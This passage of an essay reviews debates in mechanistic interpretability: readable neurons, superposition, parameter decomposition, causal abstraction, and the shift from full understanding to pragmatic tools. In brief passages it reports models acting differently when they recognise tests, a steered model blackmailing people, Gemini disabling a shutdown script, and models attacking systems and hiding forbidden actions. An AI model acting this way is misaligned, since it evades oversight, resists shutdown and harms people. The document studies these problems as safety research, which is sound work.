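A neuron can also respond to unrelated inputs and still do only one thing. Every neuron in a transformer adds a fixed vector, scaled by its activation, to the residual stream. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, from Anthropic's fellows programme, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B that is active both in a prompt about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and in one about who wrote the Gospel of John. It makes the token "John" more likely in both. A neuron that served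 two unrelated concepts would normally have to add both at once, because its vector is fixed. Shone and Dunlap found this happening in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. They usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, but most of those neurons represented concepts related to the fact.

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026) used neurons to detect harmful text. The neurons usually did worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples, as dictionary entries had in Google DeepMind's test. But steering models with neurons worked about as well as using trained methods, and it required no training beyond the model's own.

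### What readable neurons leave unexplained

*Media Monitor* (2026) summarised reactions to Cammarata's essay that MIT Technology Review had collected. Christopher Potts of Stanford University said that the essay was little more than a hunch and made the underlying problems no easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center said that people understand less than 0.01% of how the best models work, and objected that the essay makes the field look further along than it is. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but didn't think it changed the big picture significantly. Nanda also thinks that Cammarata uses the word "readable" too broadly, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* (2026).

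Hilton's 0.01% and Cammarata's 90% figures could both be right, because someone can know what every part does without knowing how the parts together produce a behaviour. Each transistor in the chip Jonas and Kording studied was a simple switch, but knowing that alone did not explain how the chip ran *Donkey Kong*. Cammarata accepts that it is an open question how much combinations of neurons matter.

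In November 2025 the research lab Transluce showed that circuits built from neurons can be both small and accurate. About a hundred neurons were enough to control whether a model matched a verb to its subject, and small groups of neurons carried out the step from Dallas to Texas. In Transluce's experience, however, neuron circuits did not explain complex behaviour.

Larger models also use more neurons at a time, though a smaller share of their total. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons each of 23 open models needs per token if its loss may rise by 2.9%, the figure from Goodfire's test. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the number rose from about 14,000 in the smallest model to about 286,000 in the largest, while the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%. The number also rose in the other three families of dense models, which compute all their neurons for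 every token.

The same study qualified Goodfire's figure. Goodfire kept 7.8% of the expert neurons but left one always-on expert untouched. With that expert included, the model keeps about 18% of its active neurons under Goodfire's rule, or 12% if all the neurons are ranked together.

Preserving nearly all of the model's predictive ability at once takes 286,000 neurons, which is too many for anyone to read to explain one word. Transluce's verb circuit shows that a narrow question can take far fewer. The count doesn't test the 90% claim, because a neuron can be readable no matter how many others are needed. inneratom-ai plans a separate labelling study to test that claim.

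In another reply, *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) noted that one reason for doing this research was to anticipate harmful behaviour in situations nobody has tested. Averages over ordinary text are weak evidence about such situations, where a neuron's rare second role might matter more than its main one.

### Superposition without unreadable neurons

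Readable neurons would not show that superposition is false, because features could still overlap elsewhere in the network. In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) takes this middle position, expecting something like superposition in the residual stream but not in the neurons, which are in the transformer's MLP layers. The residual stream needs much more compression. In Llama 3.1 8B, for example, 458,752 neurons write to a stream of only 4,096 numbers, so their output vectors can't all be at right angles. Linsefors argues that if features overlapped in the neurons as well, interference would create too much noise, and the error correction required would probably outweigh the benefit.

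On this view, researchers could read individual neurons but would still have trouble reading the connections between them. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, disagree with Cammarata and treat neurons as polysemantic. They argue that even a perfect set of features would have to communicate through the narrow residual stream, so the interference weights that had pushed Anthropic towards studying single prompts would remain. The same argument applies to perfectly readable neurons.

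### Parameter decomposition

In parameter decomposition, which Dan Braun, Lee Sharkey and colleagues introduced in January 2025, the basic unit is a component of the network's parameters rather than a neuron or a direction in activations. The method splits the parameters into a sum of components, each meant to be one mechanism. The components must be faithful, meaning that they add up to the original parameters; minimal, meaning that the network needs as few of them as possible for any one input; and simple, meaning that each uses as little of the network's machinery as possible.

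The toy network that stores three features in two dimensions makes a good example. Its matrix W has one column for each feature and splits into

W = [w₁ 0 0] + [0 w₂ 0] + [0 0 w₃]

These components are faithful because they add up to W. The decomposition is also minimal, because the first component alone gives the right output when only the first feature is active. Each component is simple because it stores a single direction. The mechanisms are separate even though the directions w₁, w₂ and w₃ overlap.

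Supporters hope that this will remove several anomalies of sparse dictionaries. A dictionary can always grow, and its entries keep splitting as it does, whereas the components have to divide up a fixed set of parameters. A component can extend over several layers. It can also use more than one dimension, so the circle of weekdays could belong to a single mechanism. "Feature" would also have a firmer definition: a property of the input that activates a particular mechanism.

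Adam Shai objected, in a reply to Sharkey's post on paradigms, that decomposing parameters repeats the old approach of decomposing activations. Both approaches do assume that a network is a sum of simple parts, few of which are in use at a time. If that assumption causes the trouble, moving to parameters won't help. Parameter decomposition still improves faithfulness, because a sparse autoencoder loses some of the information in the activations it rebuilds, while components that add up to the parameters leave nothing out.

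Researchers first tried the method on toy networks. In 2026 Goodfire applied a version called VPD to a language model and found fewer active components in the MLP layers than there are neurons. Linsefors cites this as evidence that the neurons are not in superposition, because we would otherwise expect more mechanisms than neurons. The result is only suggestive, because a method that favors using few components at a time may merge mechanisms that usually occur together.

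### When an explanation is correct

Whichever unit they choose, researchers need a way to tell a correct explanation from a merely plausible one. The most developed proposal is causal abstraction, which Atticus Geiger and colleagues have worked out since 2021. Under this proposal, a simple causal model correctly describes a network if intervening on the model always leads to the same output as the matching intervention on the network.

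Suppose a network adds three numbers, a, b and c. It might compute a + b and then add c, or compute b + c and then add a. Both explanations predict the right answer for every input, so checking its outputs on ordinary runs can't distinguish them. A researcher who suspects that an activation h holds the intermediate sum can run the network on 4, 0, 7, copy h, and paste it into a run on 1, 2, 3.

| Explanation | Value copied | Predicted output |
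|---|---|---|
| h holds a + b | 4 | 4 + 3 = 7 |
| h holds b + c | 7 | 1 + 7 = 8 |
| The network does not use h | Irrelevant | 1 + 2 + 3 = 6 |

The researcher repeats this with many pairs of inputs and counts how often the network's output agrees with each explanation.

Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, proposed a related test called causal scrubbing in 2022. A hypothesis about a circuit implies that some differences between inputs don't matter to a given part of the circuit. The researcher replaces that part's activations with those from another input that should be equivalent under the hypothesis, repeats this throughout the circuit, and measures how much of the network's performance remains. A hypothesis that every difference matters would pass automatically because it allows no replacements, so the score means little unless the hypothesis also simplifies the network.

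In real networks, a single neuron rarely holds a whole variable such as a + b. Researchers usually learn a map from a layer's activations to the causal model's variables, and restrict it to a rotation so that each variable corresponds to one or more directions. In 2025 Denis Sutter and colleagues proved that, without that restriction and under mild assumptions, a sufficiently flexible map can match almost any network to almost any algorithm.

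This is possible because a layer's activations usually contain enough information to tell the inputs apart. A flexible map can recover the input, compute the algorithm itself, and convert the result back into activations. In one experiment, Sutter and colleagues perfectly matched an algorithm for completing sentences such as "Mary and John went to the shop, and John gave a drink to" to language models that had random parameters and could not do the task at all.

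Causal abstraction therefore needs an assumption about how networks encode information. If networks encode it linearly, researchers can allow only linear maps, and a match becomes informative again. But the dictionary programme also assumes linear encoding, so the test isn't a neutral way to evaluate that programme. Without the linear assumption, researchers have no principled way to decide how complex a map may be. An explanation in terms of individual neurons needs no learned map, so the test would be much stricter if Cammarata were right about neurons.

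Other methods, including probes, sparse autoencoders and even causal analyses, have also produced plausible explanations of random networks, which had learned nothing. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) compares such explanations to a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. Because a standard analysis did not correct for the number of comparisons, it found regions of the salmon's brain that seemed to respond to emotion.

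Méloux and colleagues want researchers to treat explanations as statistical estimates, state their uncertainty and test them against specific alternatives. They also ask whether the data could single out one explanation even in principle. Bricken and colleagues had taken a step in this direction by running their autoencoder on a model with shuffled weights. Such controls can expose a false discovery whatever unit a researcher prefers, so researchers can agree on them more easily than on a definition of "feature".

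### Theories of learning

A theory of learning could provide a firmer foundation by predicting which structures training should produce. Sumio Watanabe's singular learning theory starts from the fact that many settings of a network's parameters compute the same function. Near a given solution, the volume of settings whose loss is within ε of the minimum shrinks roughly as ε^λ, where λ measures the solution's complexity. An idealised Bayesian learner with n examples selects the solution with the lowest value of nL + λ log n, where L is the average loss. As n grows, it switches from a simple solution to a more complex one that fits better. Researchers at Timaeus, an organisation that applies the theory to AI safety, have used estimates of λ to identify stages in the training of small language models, including the stage at which the ABABA circuit forms. Real training is not Bayesian, so it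 is unclear how far the theory applies to it. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, from April 2026, argues for a broader theory of training called "learning mechanics" and describes mechanistic interpretability as largely qualitative. Goodfire's prediction and simulation scores make the field modestly more quantitative by scoring descriptions that researchers used to judge by eye.

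## Complete understanding or useful tools as the aim of the field

A mature science of interpretability can mean two different things. One is a theory that explains every important part of a network's behaviour. The other is a set of methods that reliably solve particular problems, such as finding out whether a model has a hidden goal, even if nobody understands the rest of the network. Anaesthesia is mature only in the second sense, since anaesthetists can safely make patients unconscious although nobody fully understands how the drugs do it.

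Between 2023 and 2026 two of the largest interpretability teams, at Google DeepMind and Anthropic, moved from the first aim towards the second.

### Neel Nanda's change of mind

In *Interpretability Dreams* (May 2023), Olah presented Anthropic's work on superposition as the foundation for much larger hopes. Neel Nanda, who had worked under Olah before leading DeepMind's team, had similar hopes. In a September 2025 interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Nanda said that four or five years earlier he had thought researchers might learn what every neuron does and how they all fit together. One inspiration was a small model trained on modular addition, the arithmetic of a clock face. By reading its weights, Nanda discovered that it added numbers using Fourier transforms and trigonometric identities, an algorithm that nobody had given it.

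By the time of the interview, Nanda thought that full understanding "hasn't really panned out" because networks are too messy. This matters for safety because some people had hoped to certify that a model is not deceptive by explaining so much of it that no room remained for deception. Nanda no longer expects interpretability to provide such a guarantee, and doubts that anything else will. The host, Robert Wiblin, summarised this by calling the most ambitious vision "probably dead". But Nanda opposed cutting investment, and described the change as going from a low chance of an incredibly big deal to a high chance of a medium one.

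Sceptics had raised similar doubts earlier. In *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, a written debate from 2023, one participant objected that existing work explained too little of models' performance to be close to success. The same year, in *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*, Charbel-Raphaël Segerie recalled struggling to answer when someone at a talk asked what the point of the research was. Segerie had also never seen anyone in industry use GradCam, a well-known saliency map method, but presented this as a feeling, not an argument. When DeepMind's team changed course, they thanked Stephen Casper, among others, for making many of the same points earlier.

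### The pragmatic method

Nanda and seven colleagues announced the change on 1 December 2025 in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. They had spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, measuring progress by how accurately these reconstructed a model's activations. They could reduce the reconstruction error but could not tell how useful the reduction was. They learned far more once they tested the autoencoders on tasks such as detecting harmful prompts. They also thought the opportunities had changed, because models had begun to show behaviour that safety researchers had previously only predicted.

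Their method starts with a real problem whose solution would help make advanced AI safe. The systems that matter most don't exist yet, so researchers choose a proxy task, which is a measurable task on today's models that stands in for the real problem. A poor proxy can mislead them. For example, a lie detector that only catches thoughts like "I should lie now" could do well on a benchmark and still miss strategic deception. Researchers then try the simplest methods first, such as prompting, reading the model's written reasoning, or training a probe, and build something more complex only when these fail.

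Nanda's team illustrate this with work by Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic. The real problem was that a model may behave well only because it knows it is in a test. When Anthropic ran its alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misbehaviour had dropped to 0%, but the model had also become much better at recognising tests. The proxy task was to suppress that recognition. Lindsey's team took a pair of prompts, one suggesting a test and the other a conversation with a real user, and computed the difference between the activations they produced:

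v = a(test) − a(real)

They then subtracted this vector from the model's activations h while it took the alignment tests:

h′ = h − αv

The number α sets the strength of the change. With its awareness of the test partly suppressed, the model misbehaved about 8% of the time. Researchers didn't need to know how the model recognised tests to do this, and directions from sparse autoencoders worked no better than this simple difference. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk the same week, Nanda (2025) said that the field's ambitious work had been useless for this purpose.

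Another possible explanation for the 8% is that v also contained something related to misbehaviour, so subtracting it caused the misbehaviour instead of revealing it. Nanda's team don't think this happened, but they warn that researchers need to check.

The example also only partly fits the recommended method. Lindsey's team first wondered what would happen if they steered the model towards thinking it was in real use, then noticed that the steered model blackmailed people more often in the tests. Lindsey told Nanda's team that objective tasks are useful for checking a finding at the end but don't help much during the research. The case is therefore better evidence for using simple tools than for choosing a proxy task first.

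DeepMind's own study of Gemini 2.5 Pro followed the method more closely. The model was solving maths problems and had been told that it would be shut down when it asked for the next one. It sometimes disabled the shutdown script, even after an instruction to allow the shutdown. The team read its written reasoning, which suggested confusion about whether finishing the problems or shutting down took priority. When they added to the prompt that shutdown took absolute priority, Gemini always complied. They had planned to use more elaborate methods only if simple ones failed, so they didn't look inside the network.

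### Objections to pragmatism

One commenter on the pragmatic post objected that planning for impact steers people away from important discoveries. Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how their theories would change the world, especially before they had developed them. Nanda's team had anticipated this objection and thought it might be right. They want part of the field to pursue undirected research, though they disagree among themselves about how much. But they expect the field to do too much of it, because many researchers enjoy it most. They suggest checking after about two weeks of exploration whether it has produced anything testable, then deciding whether to continue.

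This argument is about how to divide the field's effort, and nobody has good figures for that. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* estimates that the equivalent of 30 to 60 full-time researchers worked on pragmatic interpretability. Nanda's team say they find it hard to tell whether ambitious reverse-engineering is overcrowded.

Another commenter doubted that today's models are good stand-ins for future ones. Researchers can currently extract secrets from a model by writing the first words of its answer, such as "My secret plan is", and letting it continue. A more capable model might expect this trick, so the commenter preferred to study models that researchers have altered to resemble future ones, for instance by teaching them about the trick. Nanda agreed that such models can test a narrow prediction, but doubted that open-ended study of them would reveal much about real systems.

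A third objection is that the pragmatic approach aims too low. According to the post *What is the alignment macro-strategy into which pragmatic interpretability fits?*, ambitious work could transform the problem, for example by guaranteeing that an AI honestly reports its beliefs, whereas pragmatic work may only strengthen existing strategies. In the 80,000 Hours interview, before announcing the pragmatic approach, Nanda compared a guarantee about a neural network to a guarantee that a particular person will never betray you. If such guarantees are impossible, the ambitious approach loses its main advantage. But the comparison doesn't prove that they are impossible, because we can read a network's neurons one by one and rerun the same decision thousands of times, which we can't do with a person.

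### Anthropic's new priorities

Anthropic's team made a similar change a year later. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) says the team had historically focused on fully understanding the mechanisms of networks by decomposing them into interpretable components and explaining how these interact. By 3 December 2026 the team was concentrating on research likely to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. It was looking for misaligned reasoning that models don't put into words, and for the root causes of unwanted behaviour. It also continued basic research on how models think and generalise from training, but at several levels of abstraction.

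Lindsey begins with the present need for interpretability, whereas Nanda's team had stressed disappointing progress. Safety researchers rely heavily on reading what models write, including their reasoning, and this may be getting less informative. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Claude and other models had also attacked real people's computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators wanted to know what the models were "thinking" at the time.

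The team has moved far from listing components. In one of its newer methods, Anthropic trains Claude to translate its internal activations into ordinary text. This text may be useful to an investigator even though it doesn't divide the network into parts.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *The Urgency of Interpretability* in April 2025. Gülen (2025) reported in *Anthropic wants to decode AI by 2027* that Amodei was very concerned about deploying powerful systems that nobody understands, and that he set the company a goal of reliably detecting most model problems by 2027. Detecting a problem doesn't require a complete explanation of the network, so the new priorities may serve this goal better than the old ones did.

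In December 2026 the goal still looked distant. Lindsey's update describes a growing need to investigate incidents after they happen and a growing worry that existing methods will miss problems. We can't infer from either what share of problems Anthropic detects, and we would need that number to judge how close the goal is.

### The case against explaining networks from the bottom up

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, thinks the field should have abandoned the ambitious aim long ago. *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (Hendrycks and Hiscott, 2025) argues for this, starting from the premise that complex systems are hard to explain in terms of their smallest parts. Meteorologists don't predict the weather by tracking molecules, and psychologists don't explain a decision by adding up neurons. A large model's weights take up terabytes, while an explanation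 a person can keep in mind might fit in less than a kilobyte. If such a short explanation captured the whole model, engineers could presumably build a far smaller model that did the same things. Any summary will therefore leave out unusual cases, which are often the dangerous ones.

Small parts can sometimes explain what happens in a complex system. A change to one amino acid in haemoglobin causes sickle-cell disease, and biologists discovered this without a complete theory of the body. Similarly, one behaviour of a model can have a short explanation even if the whole model can't. Nanda's team suspect that networks combine a legible structure, which drives much of their behaviour, with a long tail of messy rules. If so, Hendrycks and Hiscott are right about the messy rules, and therefore about guarantees, but researchers can still learn a lot from the legible structure.

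Hendrycks and Hiscott's second premise is that years of effort and millions of dollars have produced almost nothing. They cite some saliency maps that hardly changed when researchers replaced parts of the trained network with random values, and a neuron in the language model BERT that seemed to have a clear meaning on one dataset and a different one on another. DeepMind researchers spent months identifying which parts of a 70-billion-parameter model were involved in one task, and their explanation worked less well when the format of the task changed slightly. Hendrycks and Hiscott also cite DeepMind's disappointing tests of sparse autoencoders.

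Christopher Potts lists counterexamples in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*. The attention heads behind the ABABA circuit inspired improvements to state space models, an alternative to the transformer. In 2013, two researchers built the best image classifier of its time using a method for attributing a classifier's decisions. However, Potts counts all interpretability research, and the image classifier provides little evidence on whether reverse-engineering works.

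Two of Nanda's favourite examples are more relevant. In one, Anthropic researchers trained a model to have a hidden goal and asked several teams to find it. Most succeeded, and a team with a sparse autoencoder won easily. The teams also had the training data, which included a few obviously suspicious documents, so part of the achievement was a sophisticated text search. In the other, researchers extracted a strategic concept from the chess program AlphaZero and taught it to grandmasters, who could not previously solve the problems that depended on it. These examples refute the claim that the returns are close to zero, but not the narrower claim, which Nanda accepts, that complete reverse-engineering has not proved worthwhile.

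Hendrycks and Hiscott conclude from these premises that research should start with high-level properties, using representation engineering. This method studies patterns of activity across many neurons that correspond to a property such as honesty. Researchers identify a pattern and strengthen or weaken it, and they have used this to make models more honest, more resistant to attack, and unable to recall dangerous knowledge. Hendrycks and Hiscott add that a model often behaves much the same after losing an entire layer, which suggests to them that the organisation of the parts matters more than any one part.

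The steering of Sonnet 4.5 is strong evidence for this approach, since it used a single pattern of that kind. The argument from missing layers is weaker, since we can learn what a kidney does even though people can live with only one. Like probes, representation engineering works best when researchers already know which property to look for, whereas sparse autoencoders have revealed unexpected ones, such as a model's internal signal for whether it recognises a person's name.

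The dispute is also partly about what "mechanistic" means. Representation engineering reads and changes a model's activations, so it counts as mechanistic under DeepMind's broad definition. Hendrycks and Hiscott object specifically to the demand for an account of neurons and circuits.

### The case for keeping the ambitious aim

Leo Gao of OpenAI replied to the pragmatists four days after Nanda's team published their post. *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025) compares simple methods to debugging a program by printing a few values at a time. Each experiment gives a little information, and the results together can be misleading. Full understanding would be like a proper debugger, which can reveal several wrong assumptions at once. Such understanding matters most when two explanations predict the same behaviour, as when a scheming model acts like an honest one.

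Gao's second reason is that future systems will probably differ from today's. Researchers who know why a safety method works have a better chance of predicting whether it will keep working. Without that knowledge, they are like someone who repairs software by changing settings until it works and can't tell when the repair will fail.

The best evidence that the ambitious aim is achievable comes from models that OpenAI trained to be easier to understand. Most of their weights are zero, so each neuron has few connections. Gao compares the resulting circuits with a well-known one from 2022, which explained how a model completes sentences like the one about Mary and John:

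| | 2022 circuit | Circuits in OpenAI's sparse models |
|---|---|---|
| Size | Over two dozen attention heads of 64 channels each, so more than 1,500 channels | About six attention channels and neurons |
| MLP neurons | Not explained | Included |
| Model | Trained in the ordinary way | Trained from scratch to be sparse |

The behaviours are only roughly similar in complexity. To check a circuit, Gao and colleagues replaced the activations of everything outside it with their averages over the model's whole training data, and tested whether the behaviour survived. This is slightly stricter than averaging over examples of the task, because an average over those examples can preserve information about the task. Gao says people can often fully understand one of these circuits in a day.

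The last row of the table gives the main limitation. Finding a small circuit in a specially trained model doesn't show that an ordinary model contains one, though Gao expects researchers can extend the technique to existing models. Neurons and connections chosen at random from the sparse models are also much harder to interpret than those in the selected circuits. Gao accepts that the method itself can't scale to the most capable models, but hopes to build a fully interpretable equivalent of GPT-1, OpenAI's 2018 language model, and learn from it how to interpret larger ones.

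Gao also disputes the idea that ambitious research lacks feedback. Researchers can replace a model's activations with ones predicted from their explanations, or apply causal scrubbing to a circuit, and measure how much performance the model loses. Every method currently scores zero on the strictest tests, so researchers use weaker ones and try to work up to the strictest. This gives them a usable measure of progress, though the zero scores also show how far away the goal is.

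A commenter doubted that complete understanding is a coherent goal, because a person can't hold all the detail of a large model in mind, and being certain of the answer to even one question would require ruling out hidden structure everywhere else. The commenter saw no reason to call the work ambitious instead of pragmatic if researchers settle for more reliable answers. Another commenter defended the distinction. When developers use a simple signal to select or train models, they may end up with models whose problems the signal no longer detects. A deeper understanding might be harder to evade, and would let developers correct the cause of a problem. Nobody has tested this, because nobody yet understands a large model that deeply.

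### Whether shared tasks could make a paradigm

Some companies are betting that the methods are ready for use. Goodfire's *on optimism for interpretability* argues that engineers can make the most advanced systems understandable, and its *intentional design* proposes using interpretability to steer what models learn during training. In November 2026 OpenAI announced that Goodfire would be one of four outside organisations carrying out assessments inside the company. According to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye*, the two companies had also discussed an acquisition or partnership, and OpenAI's chief executive was particularly interested in Cammarata's work on neurons. This interest shows demand for the tools but is poor evidence that they work.

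If the tools did work, researchers might share a paradigm without sharing a theory. One reader of the pragmatic post pointed to Kuhn's remark that a paradigm gains its status by being more successful than its competitors at solving a few problems that researchers regard as acute. A proxy task such as finding a hidden goal could let supporters of neurons, dictionary entries and parameter components compete by a shared standard of success, even while they disagree about what a feature is.

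A field that aimed at useful tools would not automatically share a unit of analysis or a method. Nanda's team tell researchers to use whatever works, including prompting, and say their approach is broader than mechanistic interpretability. Teams also choose tasks to suit their own strengths, so they don't yet have a common set of tasks.

In what Kuhn called normal science, researchers who share a paradigm can be confident that a puzzle has a solution, and they know roughly what it would look like. Kuhn contrasted such puzzles with pressing problems such as curing cancer, which may have no solution of the expected kind. Detecting deception in a future AI is closer to curing cancer. A proxy task turns part of that problem into something researchers can solve and score, but they would need a theory, or long experience with real systems, to know whether a solution will carry over to the full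 problem. On Kuhn's account, shared tasks could help a paradigm form by showing which solutions are worth copying, but they would amount to a paradigm only if researchers began to apply the same solution to new problems.
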